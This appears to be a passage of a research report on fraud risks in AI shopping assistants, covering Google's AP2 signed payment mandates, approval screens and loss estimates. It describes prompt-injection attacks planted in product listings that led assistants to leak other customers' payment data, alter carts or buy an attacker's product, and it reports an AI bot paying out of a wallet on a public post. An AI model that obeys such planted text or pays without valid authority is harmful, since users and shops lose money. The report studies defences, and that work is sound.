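Attackers also respond to monitoring. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort moves it from attacks the defender can detect to ones the defender can't, so more spending on detection increases the undetected harm. Real attackers don't have a fixed amount of effort, and some will give up when the easy attacks stop working. Still, the result is a reason not to judge monitoring only by the number of frauds it catches. Nagaraj and Lee prefer not to let the assistant make certain payments at all, since this removes both the means of theft and the reason to attempt it.

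Attacks succeed less often against better models, and a developer can give the improvement to every user at once. Models still differ in how well they resist attacks. Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* reports that researchers at the security company Zscaler manipulated four of 26 models into making payments. Callsign, which sells identity checks to banks, presents this result as alarming, but the other 22 models did not pay.

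If purchases grow a hundredfold, the attack success rate has to fall a hundredfold to keep total losses level, other things being equal. Recent models have improved fast enough to make such a drop plausible for known kinds of planted instructions. It is much less plausible for false facts and fake shops, which injection tests mostly leave out.

### How easily a payment can be reversed

The same attack can cause very different net losses depending on how the assistant paid. The last column below applies European figures for all payment fraud to the example's gross loss of $4,000 a day.

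| Method | How the money can come back | Share of fraud losses that users bore, European Economic Area, 2024 | Users' net loss from $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The bank reverses the payment through a chargeback, often weeks later | 38% | $1,520 |
| Instant bank transfer | The user's bank asks the receiving bank to return it, or refunds the user itself | About 85% for all credit transfers | $3,400 |
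| Cryptocurrency | The payee sends it back | No comparable figure | Up to $4,000 |

The card figure comes from PwC Legal, which also reports that users' share ranged from 12% to over 87% depending on the country. The European banking regulator attributes the 85% figure for transfers mainly to scams that tricked users into starting the payment themselves (EBA, 2025). An assistant tricked by a fake invoice would make much the same kind of payment, so the 85% figure may be a better guide to assistants than it first appears.

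Speed makes transfers harder to recover. Since October 2025, banks in the eurozone have had to complete instant transfers within ten seconds, which leaves seconds for fraud checks that could once take hours, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. A user who pays by card can dispute the payment long after the shop has the money. This difference matters especially for delegated purchases, because the user may not look at the order until the parcel fails to arrive.

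With cryptocurrency, no bank can force a return, although most of the money taken from Grok's wallet did come back.

Large losses in the United States follow the same pattern. People who reported fraud in 2025 named credit cards most often as the payment method, but they lost the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Elaborate investment scams explain some of the gap, since few people pay $100,000 by card. Criminals also have a reason to prefer payments that victims can't reverse.

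A refund can reduce the user's loss to zero and leave the total loss unchanged. British banks repaid £354.3 million to people whom criminals had tricked into making transfers in 2025, or 61% of the losses, according to UK Finance (2026). Seers, reporting for Reuters, notes that Britain is the only country that requires such repayments. Much of that money came from the banks, while the criminals kept what they had stolen. The share recovered in the formula therefore depends on whose loss one is calculating.

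### Harm beyond stolen money

Small overpayments could add up to more than outright theft. Suppose, again with invented figures, that planted claims lead assistants to pay $3 too much on 1% of 1,000,000 daily purchases. That adds up to $30,000 a day, compared with $4,000 for theft in the worked example. Hardly anyone disputes $3, so almost none of the money is recovered, and the net loss is more than 37 times the $800 net loss from theft. Overpayments can also happen without an attacker. Quick, Colter and colleagues (2025), in *The Next Wave Arrives*, warn that a company could design its shopping agent to steer people towards expensive products that earn it a higher commission.

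An unwanted subscription also starts small, but at $15 a month it costs more than the $80 theft by the sixth month if the user doesn't notice it. The script that Unit 42 found was aimed at this kind of subscription.

The formula puts no price on personal data, and a chargeback can't recover it. A user can't change a date of birth the way a bank can replace a card number within days. Quick and colleagues point out that a financial agent may hold spending habits, location history, employment status and clues about the user's health. A thief could use such details against the same person years later, when it would be very hard to trace the theft to a shopping trip.

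Honest sellers can lose money without dealing with the assistant. If a false recall notice steers assistants away from the $109 shoes, the seller sees only that sales have fallen. In *Who Pays the Price?*, attacks on sellers (such as malicious cancellations, inflated orders and distorted reviews) succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs, compared with about 50% for attacks on users. The attacks on sellers also disrupted the user's task about twice as often, so users may be more likely to notice them.

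Sellers can also lose money from attacks on users. If a deceived assistant has a pair of shoes sent to a stranger and the cardholder disputes the charge, the shop generally loses both the shoes and the payment. Quick and colleagues explain that when no physical card is present, liability generally falls on the shop's bank, which passes it on to the shop by contract. Merchants bore 49.9% of American debit card fraud losses in 2023, banks 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%, according to Federal Reserve data for large card issuers reported in PPC Land's *Banks profit six times their costs*. The banks' share was 59.8% in 2011.

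Spreading the losses this way can weaken the incentive to prevent them. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when institutions' failures spread to one another, each institution will invest too little in prevention if left to itself, because it considers only the losses that come back to it. The company behind a shopping assistant is in a similar position if shops, banks and users pay for most of the assistant's mistakes.

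## What do signed payment authorisations prove?

When an assistant pays for the wrong thing, the user, the shop and the bank all need to know what the user authorised. An ordinary card payment provides little evidence of this, because it looks the same whether the user chose the item or a planted review misled the assistant into buying it. Several companies have therefore designed payment schemes that keep a signed record of the user's permission.

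Researchers have tested one of them, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in some detail. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Its development is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns any text, such as an order, into a short string of characters, and changing the order by one cent produces a completely different string. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone used that key and that the text has not changed since, but not that the signer understood the text or was right to sign it.

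### When the user approves the final cart

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent is the assistant, the merchant is the shop, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The credential provider, usually a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what they are about to approve. One company can fill several roles. A language model may handle most of the roles, but ordinary software must handle the trusted surface and every check of a mandate.

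There are two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and a Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the payment method. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes how they work in a human-present purchase, such as the $126 order for running shoes:

1. The assistant fills the cart. The shop writes out the order and its price in a record called a checkout, and signs it.
2. The assistant drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Both contain the hash of the shop's signed checkout.
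3. The trusted surface displays the contents. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the current cart and asks its payment processor to collect the money.
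6. The processor checks that the token and the Payment Mandate belong to this checkout. The processor and the shop then each issue a signed receipt.

The shared hash links the mandates to one checkout. If the shop raised the price to $162 after the user's approval, the new checkout would have a different hash and the mandates would no longer match it. The hashes also wouldn't match if a thief copied the Payment Mandate and tried to buy a television with it. The shop can't easily deny its terms, because the Checkout Mandate includes the checkout that the shop signed. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shared format for orders that works with AP2, the signature on the Checkout Mandate covers the shop's signature, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

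What a signature proves also depends on whose key signs for the user. AP2 accepts either the user's own key or, if the other parties trust it, the key of the company that provides the assistant. A signature made with the company's key proves only that the company vouched for the user's approval, which would be weaker evidence if the user and the company later disagreed about what the screen had shown.

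### When the assistant completes the purchase alone

In a human-not-present purchase, the user has to give permission before there is a cart to approve, so they approve open mandates, which contain conditions. Later, the assistant prepares closed mandates for a particular cart and signs them with its own key.

Suppose the user wants running shoes for under $120 and doesn't want to be asked again. The assistant drafts an open Checkout Mandate that lists acceptable shoes and shops, and an open Payment Mandate with a maximum of $140, which allows for delivery and tax. The trusted surface shows these conditions to the user and signs the mandates after the user approves. Each open mandate contains the assistant's public key, so a thief who copied it could not use it without the assistant's secret key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the assistant finish the task.

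The assistant then finds the $109 pair, which comes to $126 in total, and the shop signs a checkout as before. The assistant signs two closed mandates, each containing the hash of the checkout and a second hash that ties it to its open mandate. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates, and the shop receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates. Both must check the signatures, the hashes and the conditions. The provider confirms that $126 is below $140 and that the payee is permitted, and the shop confirms that the shoes are on the list.

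The conditions can be detailed. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes limits on the amount, the payees, the payment methods, the dates, the number of repeat purchases and the total budget. A Checkout Mandate can limit the shops and the items. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user allows one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one order of socks. A cart with the blue shoes and the socks passes, but a cart with both pairs of shoes fails. A shop that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to return and approve the final cart before it proceeds.

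### What the signatures guarantee, and what they leave out

If the keys stay secret and every party does its checks, nobody can alter an authorised purchase without another party noticing. This guarantee covers only what the signed records contain. AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to the shopping format, so a delivery address, for example, is protected only if the checkout includes it.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how the assistant chose what to buy. Suppose the false recall notice from the earlier example leads the assistant to buy the $118 pair instead of the $109 one, for about $136 with delivery and tax. If both pairs are on the user's list, every check passes, because the shop has signed an accurate checkout, the assistant has signed valid mandates, and the total is below $140. The records prove that the user permitted such a purchase, but they don't include the false recall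 notice that led to it.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* doesn't dispute this. It assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on the conditions in the mandates to limit what a deceived assistant can do. According to the document, checking these conditions ensures that the worst-case effects "are strictly bounded". This approach is sensible, but it works only if somebody sets suitable conditions and somebody else enforces them.

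### Attacks that happen before the signature

The first published attacks on AP2 targeted an earlier version of the protocol. For *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built an AP2 shopping system with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and repeatedly gave it the same request, for basketball shoes to wear outdoors. In ten ordinary trials, no irrelevant product came first. After they planted an instruction in a product description, the attacker's product came first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted. The test measured rankings rather than purchases, so a user could still have chosen another pair.

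In a second attack, a dishonest user tried to talk the assistant into revealing another customer's data. The assistant revealed it in 2 of 10 trials and made a partial attempt to get it in 3 more. With so few trials, the true success rate could be between about 3% and 56%. Debi and colleagues showed that valid mandates don't prevent such attacks, but they tested only one task and one model, which isn't enough to establish how often the attacks succeed.

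In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran much larger tests in September on the sample software that accompanies AP2 version 0.2. Like Debi and colleagues, they use the protocol's older names for the mandates. An intent mandate recorded the user's goal, roughly as an open Checkout Mandate does now, and a cart mandate recorded the final cart. In all three attack families, a dishonest merchant planted text in product descriptions.

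| Attack family | What the planted text does | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Tells the assistant to look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials |
| Branded Whisper | Tells the assistant to change the cart, for example by adding an item or changing the price or payee | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials |
| Selection Whisper | Makes a factual claim, for example that the cheaper product has been discontinued | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 trials |

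Both models are small and cheap. AP2's sample assistants use Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is its successor. Because the models differ, the third rate can't be compared directly with the other two. Selection Whisper succeeded 23.3% of the time on the older model, so upgrading to the newer one would have roughly tripled the attack's success rate.

The rates for the first two families apply to a persistent attacker, because Louck and colleagues tried three rounds of wording and report the last. In the first round, Vault Whisper succeeded 32% of the time and Branded Whisper 14%. The trials were automated, so they don't measure how many altered carts a person would have approved.

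The 90% figure is less alarming than it looks. The attack revealed a description of a card, such as its brand and last four digits, not a number that a thief could use. It worked because the sample wallet accepted any customer's email address from the assistant. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that a wallet that checked which customer was logged in would prevent the leak. Google accepted their report as a bug of moderate severity. Still, the attack shows a limit of mandates, because the assistant looks up payment methods before there is a cart, when there is no mandate to check yet.

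Selection Whisper is more worrying because the assistant buys a real product at its listed price, which leaves nothing inconsistent in the records. Louck and colleagues tested the attack on 17 Google models, and it succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time. Larger models were not safer, with a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the false claim 41.1% of the time.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so only 1.2% of the time, though this figure covers Selection Whisper alone. It declined to recommend the unfamiliar, expensive brand, suggested a third product, or asked the merchant whether the cheaper one was in stock. Asking would do little good if the merchant was lying, but the other two responses would still protect the user.

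These results also support the earlier argument that models are more likely to act on false factual claims than on false commands. Louck and colleagues used both to promote a product to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model followed an explicit instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%) and acted on a factual claim in 9 of 32 (28%), but the scenarios differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Across 27 models, the factual claims succeeded 71.8% of the time.

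A smaller test suggests that the weakness extends to finished products. When the researchers pasted a misleading sentence into a chat with Google's consumer assistant, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant found the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, compared with none of 12 when the page lacked the sentence. Its filter seems to have protected the chat but not the pages it read, where a seller's claims would appear. The default model was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Google's current generation, Gemini 4, may do better.

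Louck and colleagues conclude that customers cannot buy resistance to attacks, because neither a model's price nor the company that makes it predicts how well it resists them. That seems too pessimistic for a business that runs one assistant, since it could test several models and choose one that performs like Opus 5. The conclusion is more convincing for the people who maintain AP2, because they can't control which models other companies use.

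### Do the conditions limit the damage?

Louck and colleagues also tested AP2's own safeguard against deceived assistants. They collected successful attacks on 27 models and checked the results against a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount.

The payee list blocked all 634 payments that an attacker had redirected. A maximum equal to the listed price blocked all 534 inflated charges, in which the price had risen from $349 to $401.35. Both conditions let through all 597 carts with an unwanted extra item, because the total had not changed. AP2's condition on items, which limits how many of each product the cart may contain, should catch many of these carts, but this test did not include it. Louck and colleagues propose another check that compares the signed cart with the listings the assistant saw.

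Conditions are less effective when the assistant chooses a poor product. A tight maximum blocked all 567 carts in which the assistant had picked the attacker's more expensive product, but a generous budget would have let them through. In the shoe example, a limit of $130 would allow the $109 pair, at $126 in total, and block the $118 pair, at about $136. But to set that limit, the user would have to know roughly what the right pair costs, which means doing much of the shopping first.

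The authorisation also has to contain conditions. AP2's sample assistant for human-not-present purchases fills in a payee list and an amount range, but the one for human-present purchases leaves the conditions empty, and the software treats an empty list as passing. There is some reason for this, since a user who is present approves the exact cart, but it leaves the user's attention as the only protection against a bad choice.

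An attacker can also try to influence the conditions themselves, since the assistant drafts them. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a user who wants a camera for no more than $50. The merchant's terms falsely suggest that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. The assistant drafts an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on the payee, and the user accepts the explanation for the higher limit. The merchant later charges $80, and every signature is valid.

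The demonstration depended on an earlier mistake by the assistant's developer, which had weakened a rule for reporting such changes to the user. The user also saw the higher limit, though with a misleading explanation. The attack is therefore harder than planting one review, but it shows that a mandate can contain the wrong limit before anyone enforces it.

Another weakness is that an assistant might use the same open mandate at two shops, so a $140 limit could lead to $280 of spending. AP2 forbids the assistant to sign overlapping purchases unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. Credential providers and payment processors may reject a second attempt, but AP2 does not require them to. Enforcement therefore relies mainly on the assistant, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. The rule would be much stronger if the wallet had to count the purchases. AP2 does provide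 a total budget for repeat purchases, but that also works only if somebody adds up the payments.

### Weaknesses in the surrounding software

Planted text is only one way to attack a signed payment. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 in August 2026, even though they assumed nobody could break the cryptography. Ten involve manipulating the information the assistant relies on or how it uses its tools. The others include stealing signing keys, replacing trusted software, reusing old permissions and losing the records needed to settle a dispute.

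They rated eight of the 48 as high-risk in at least one of five ways of building an AP2 system. Each score averages a standard severity rating with a rating for features specific to AI agents, both out of 10, and multiplies the result by 0.97 because the attacks exist only as demonstrations. Poisoning the assistant's information before the signature, for example, received

(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2.

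The high-risk band starts at 7.0, so a slightly lower rating for either part would have moved this threat into the medium band. The scores assume that a company has no safeguards. They are useful for deciding what to fix first but don't predict how often anyone will attempt an attack.

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated all eight high-risk threats on a system they built themselves, because they found no complete public AP2 deployment to test. Researchers have shown failures in a laboratory or in sample software, but they haven't observed them in customers' purchases through AP2.

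*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, July 2026) reports 33 flaws that work whichever language model the assistant uses: 11 in CoralOS, 8 in Fetch.ai's uAgents and 14 in AP2's sample software. One of the CoralOS findings combines three others, so there are 32 separate flaws. CoralOS and uAgents are software for running agents that work together and can pay in cryptocurrency.

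Some of these flaws undermine the checks that mandates depend on. In AP2's sample software, for instance, two requests that arrive at almost the same moment may both redeem one payment token, because the software checks whether the token is unused before marking it as used. Louck tested this kind of error and found that it never occurred when one process handled all the requests. With two processes, the software accepted both requests in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the delay, and in every trial with precise timing.

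Louck reports a 100% success rate wherever he measured an attack on a running system, apart from attacks that depend on timing or on the model. That figure means an attack works reliably once the attacker is in the right position, such as in control of a directory that agents consult. Because it doesn't account for how hard that position is to reach, it can't be compared with success rates for planted text. The evidence is also weaker for AP2 than for CoralOS. Louck confirmed most of the CoralOS flaws on running systems, but he found the AP2 flaws by reading code and tested only one of them on a running system.

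Of the 14 AP2 flaws, eight appear in both versions of the sample software and three appear only in the Python version. Louck attributes the remaining three to the protocol's design, including a failure to enforce limits on payees. That is hard to reconcile with version 0.2 of the protocol, which requires the credential provider to check any payee list in a mandate. He may mean that a mandate doesn't have to include such a list. Google's reward programme for security reports declined his AP2 findings, but that doesn't settle whether the flaws are real.

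These flaws should be easier to fix than a model's judgement. If a wallet checks a token and marks it as used in a single step, the token can't be redeemed twice, whatever the assistant has read.

### What other payment schemes authenticate

Visa, Mastercard, Coinbase, and OpenAI together with Stripe have their own schemes, which authenticate different parts of a purchase.

| Scheme | What it authenticates | What it leaves open |
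|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | The user's approval of a cart or a set of conditions, and the link between the order and the payment | Whether the assistant chose well |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The identity of the agent that contacts a shop | What the user asked the agent to buy |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | A record of what the user authorised | Whether to stop a bad purchase before it happens |
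| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | The user's confirmation, and a payment token for one cart | Whether the assistant recommended the right product |
| Coinbase's x402 | A signed permission to transfer a limited amount of cryptocurrency | Whether the goods are right or will arrive |

The Visa entry is based on *Protocol Deep Dive*, a set of online research notes written when AP2 was at version 0.1, so some details may have changed. The OpenAI/Stripe and Coinbase entries come from a companion page, *Security and Trust*, which describes OpenAI and Stripe's scheme as it worked in the now-retired Instant Checkout. Louck and colleagues describe Mastercard's scheme as a source of evidence for disputes, not a way to prevent payments.

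Visa's scheme would help a shop that wants to know which agents are visiting, as Home Depot does, but it would not help when an agent with a genuine identity has been misled by a false review. Similarly, the token in OpenAI and Stripe's scheme prevents a thief from spending the money on a different cart, but the assistant may have filled the original cart badly.

The schemes can also be combined. In one example from AP2's documentation, an assistant authorised by an AP2 mandate pays through x402. A shop could also use one scheme to identify the assistant and another to check what the user allowed. But none of the five authenticates the product information the assistant relied on, so combining them would not expose a false recall notice.

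### The case for signing anyway

A defender of AP2 can reasonably answer that no payment system checks whether a purchase is wise. A customer's signature is useful to a bank even though the bank doesn't check whether the customer has picked the best running shoes. In this view, mandates should prevent tampering, keep spending within the user's limits and leave good evidence if something goes wrong.

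The evidence supports much of this defence. In Louck and colleagues' test, payee lists and spending limits blocked every redirected payment and inflated charge. Requiring a signed mandate would probably also have prevented the theft from Grok's wallet in May 2026, because Bankrbot accepted a public post as permission to pay. A stolen AP2 mandate is also far less useful to a thief than a stolen card number, since it is valid for only one order or one assistant.

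Mandates should also help investigators. Today, a bank may not learn that an assistant placed a disputed order. With mandates, the bank could compare the conditions the user signed with the cart the assistant bought. AP2's stated aim is to give payment networks evidence for deciding who is accountable. It leaves the rules for those decisions to others.

The same documentation also presents signed proof of intent as a direct answer to assistants that misunderstand their users or invent facts. Signed proof addresses these errors only when the mistake breaks a signed condition or the user notices it before approving. If the assistant misunderstands the user while drafting the mandate and the user doesn't notice, the signed mandate records the misunderstanding as the user's intent.

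A complete record could even make some mistakes harder to contest. A user who received the $118 shoes because of a false recall notice would have to explain why a purchase within their signed limits was wrong. The best evidence would be the page with the notice, but AP2's mandates and receipts don't preserve it, and the attacker may already have deleted it.

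## What does approving each purchase protect against?

A signed mandate can record a user's approval of a cart, but its value depends on what the user saw and how carefully they looked. ChatGPT Wallet requires approval for every purchase, so it depends on the user in the same way.

### How ChatGPT Wallet asks for approval

The user adds a card to ChatGPT Wallet once. The assistant can then search for running shoes and fill a cart, but it can't pay through the wallet on its own. The user sees the items, the total and the card that will be charged, then approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card* that each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network issues a payment token only after the approval. According to Pogorelec, neither the assistant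 nor the shop receives the real card details.

An attacker who deceives the assistant during the search can't use the wallet to pay, because the token doesn't exist until the user approves. The attacker can't supply the approval either, since that takes the user's own face or finger. This improves on the Amazon Echo, which accepted a recorded "yes". But the check only confirms who approved the purchase, and a user can unlock a payment with a glance without reading the total.

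The approval screen is part of ChatGPT Wallet, so the same company provides both the assistant and the screen. Constantin and Pogorelec both say the user reviews the items, the total and the card. Neither mentions the shop's name or the delivery address, or says whether the token works only at the approved shop and for the approved total. If the token worked at any shop, a deceived assistant could get approval for a $126 order at a real shop and then enter the token at a fake one.

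Approval also covers only payments that go through the wallet. Many people save a card in their accounts with the shops they use, and an assistant that can log in to one of those accounts may be able to order without the wallet.

### Shopify's buyer-approved checkout

Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other businesses, introduced a similar check on 13 October 2026 but put it in a different place. Its Shop MCP service lets an assistant search a catalogue of more than a billion products, build a cart and open the checkout at the merchant's store. EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that the shopper must approve the amount and the payment method before the order goes through. Signing in is optional and lets shoppers use saved addresses and Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service.

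Approving a purchase at the shop's own checkout has an advantage when the shop is honest but the assistant is unreliable. The checkout shows the order the shop is about to fill, so if a planted review has led the assistant to add a warranty, the warranty should appear there whatever the assistant has told the user. Checkout approval is much less useful against a dishonest shop, which can show an accurate checkout for a bad product.

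### What the screen has to do

An approval screen is only reliable if the assistant can't alter it. If the language model writes the order summary, an attacker who can influence the model can also influence what the user reads. The model might leave out the warranty or describe a fake shop as the real one. AP2 avoids this by requiring ordinary software to run the screen. That software should take the order details directly from the shop and keep the assistant's comments visibly separate.

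The screen also has to show every item, the payee, the delivery address and the total, since an attacker can change anything it leaves out without the user noticing. The approval must apply to exactly those details, or the user could approve one order and pay for another.

European payment law already contains a partial version of this last requirement, called dynamic linking. Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be valid only for that amount and payee, so changing either invalidates it. The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering.

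Dynamic linking ties the approval code to the amount and the payee, so if a shop raised the price after the user approved, the user would have to approve again. But it was designed for payments, not shopping, so it doesn't cover the items or the delivery address. An attacker could have the order sent to a stranger and the code would still be valid. AP2's mandates also cover the items, but not always the address.

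### Which changes a user can see

Even a screen that meets all these conditions can reveal only some of the five kinds of change an attack can make.

| What changes | What a complete approval screen shows | Can a careful user catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of product | The $118 pair, for about $136 with delivery and tax | Only if the user already knows about the $109 pair |
| Cart or price | An added warranty and a higher total | Yes |
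| Payee or address | The name of the payee and the delivery address | Usually, though a fake shop may have a convincing name |
| Credential | Nothing, if the assistant types a card number into a site outside the wallet | No |
| Memory | Nothing, because saving a false note isn't a purchase | No |

Approving each purchase works best against the changes that look most like theft. A user who asked for one pair of shoes can see a warranty in the cart or notice that the parcel is going to another city. The payment token protects the real card number inside the wallet, whether or not the user reads the approval screen.

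The choice of product is the hardest thing for approval to protect. Suppose a page falsely lists the $109 pair as unavailable, so the assistant picks the $118 pair. The shop, shoes, address and total on the approval screen are all correct. The user never saw the page with the false statement, and nothing in the final order contradicts it. Commercial influence could also go unnoticed. EconoTimes reports that Shopify has raised the possibility that developers could earn money from promoted placements, and a screen that lists only the order wouldn't show whether a placement had affected the assistant's choice.

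A better screen could list the closest alternative and the reason for rejecting it, such as "$109 pair: described as unavailable by this seller". This would help only if the user had time to check the claim with another shop, and the assistant would still be supplying the explanation. In the camera demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, the user accepted a higher spending limit because the assistant passed on the merchant's false reason.

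### Do people read what they approve?

The most relevant research is from online banking. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization in Online Bank Security Systems* (2008), AlZomai, AlFayyadh and colleagues asked people to make transfers at a simulated bank. The bank texted them the destination account and a code, and they were supposed to check the account before entering the code. In some transfers, the researchers changed the account number. These attacks succeeded 21% of the time when the researchers changed five or more digits, and 61% of the time when they changed only one.

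The message in that experiment was accurate, so the failures came from how participants read it. People might do better with an approval screen, because a shop's name is easier to recognise than an account number. But the participants had chosen the payee themselves and had the correct number to compare, while someone whose assistant has picked an unfamiliar shop has nothing to compare the name with.

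Repetition makes people less careful. For *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had participants respond to the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed the text in one field. With the ordinary pop-up, participants who had seen it many times were about a third as likely to respond to the change as those who had seen it only a few times. Repetition had much less effect with two designs that forced people to interact with the text in that field. A wallet could similarly ask the user to select the shop's name or type the total before an unusual payment, though few people would put up with that for every grocery order.

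*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell, then partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing phone apps heeded permission warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance. If purchase approvals work the same way, someone who approves two orders a week will probably read them more carefully than someone who approves twenty a day.

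None of these three studies involved purchases by AI assistants, and Louck and colleagues' automated tests of altered carts don't fill that gap. The nearest evidence on assistants is about programming. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have replaced approval with looser supervision. That is reasonable for code, which a programmer can usually undo, but less suited to payments, because a user who notices a problem after the purchase can no longer interrupt it.

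People also get very little practice at spotting attacks from shopping. If attackers succeed in one purchase in 20,000, the invented baseline used earlier to estimate losses, a user who approves ten purchases a week would wait an average of about 38 years to see a successful attack. Ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong size, are surely far more common and give users a better reason to keep reading approval requests.

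### Should assistants stop asking?

OpenAI regards approval of every purchase as a starting point. Once users can set limits in advance instead, it expects "enhanced safeguards", including biometric checks and records of authorisation, according to the statement quoted in Steele. A fingerprint would then confirm the limits, and the user might not see the cart at all. Visa's Jack Forestell has described a similar progression, Global News reports. During the beta stage of Visa's ChatGPT payments, customers approve a notification before each transaction. Forestell suggested that after a thousand approvals, an agent might offer to stop checking with the user. Given the research on repetition, the user may have stopped reading the notifications long before then, so a thousand approvals would be weak evidence that the assistant could be trusted to buy without checking.

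Some services already let users skip approval. Shopify's *Using Shop with personal AI agents* describes a separate connection for personal agents such as OpenClaw. By default, the agent prepares a checkout with the items and shipping address, and the user reviews it and pays. Users can instead turn on "Pay without approval" and set a weekly, monthly or total budget. The agent then charges the card the user used last and tries the other saved cards if that fails, so the user no longer reviews the cart or chooses the card. MoonPay's PayBox, a wallet for Claude and ChatGPT agents, lets users limit it to purchases under $100 or require notice before any purchase, according to Fortune (2026), but notice protects users as well as approval does only if the payment waits for their answer.

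Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of the company Integria AI, goes further than OpenAI and argues that users should no longer have to approve every purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) calls an agent that needs such approval "a faster checkout button, not an agent". The argument has force because much of the benefit of delegation is not having to think about small purchases. A user who has to study every cart saves only the time it takes to fill one. The research on repetition also supports Wagman's case, since people who have to approve every purchase may gradually stop looking at what they approve.

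Wagman's own example shows what approval is good for. An agent with a $5,000 budget books a family holiday with nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Each payment is authorised, and each company delivers what the agent ordered. A parent who saw the dates before paying would probably have caught the wrong weekend. The missing bags would be easier to overlook, since people are better at noticing an unwanted item than an absent one. The hotel's distance from the beach might not appear on the approval screen.

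Wagman proposes that the agent's instructions include conditions for asking the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The practical disagreement is therefore about which purchases still need approval. There are good reasons to keep approval for large purchases and for those that are hard to reverse.

Suppose an assistant makes 40 purchases a month, of which 36 cost $15 on average and four cost $150. If it asks only about purchases over $50, the user approves four carts a month instead of 40, which is few enough to read properly, and still reviews $600 of the $1,140 spent, or 53%. However, an attacker can stay under the threshold and order repeatedly. EU Delegated Regulation 2018/389 limits a similar risk in online payments. It lets banks skip the full security check for payments of up to €30, but only until the payments since the last check exceed €100 in total or five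 in number. A shopping wallet could also limit the number of purchases between approvals, in addition to any spending cap.

The risk of a purchase depends on more than the amount. A $150 pair of shoes bought by card from a shop that accepts returns is fairly safe to leave to an assistant, because the user can send the shoes back or dispute the charge. A $40 cryptocurrency payment to a stranger is riskier in one important respect, since only the recipient can return the money. The assistant should also ask before making an instant bank transfer, buying a nonrefundable ticket or paying a new payee for the first time. If a user normally buys from the same three shops, an approval request for a fourth would be unusual enough to get their attention.

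These conditions are much stronger if the wallet enforces them than if the assistant does. Shopify advises users who allow purchases without approval to tell their agent not to buy from stores that refuse returns. A careful assistant will follow that instruction, but it has to learn the returns policy from the shop, and a dishonest shop can lie about it. A wallet can check whether a payment is over $50, goes to a new payee or uses cryptocurrency without interpreting a web page.

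## Which limits still hold when the assistant has been deceived?

Structural limits, the restrictions that ordinary software enforces outside the language model, still hold when the assistant has been deceived. For example, a wallet that refuses payments over $50 will block them whether the assistant has read an honest review or a planted one. These limits reduce what an attacker gains by deceiving the model, but they don't make the model harder to deceive.

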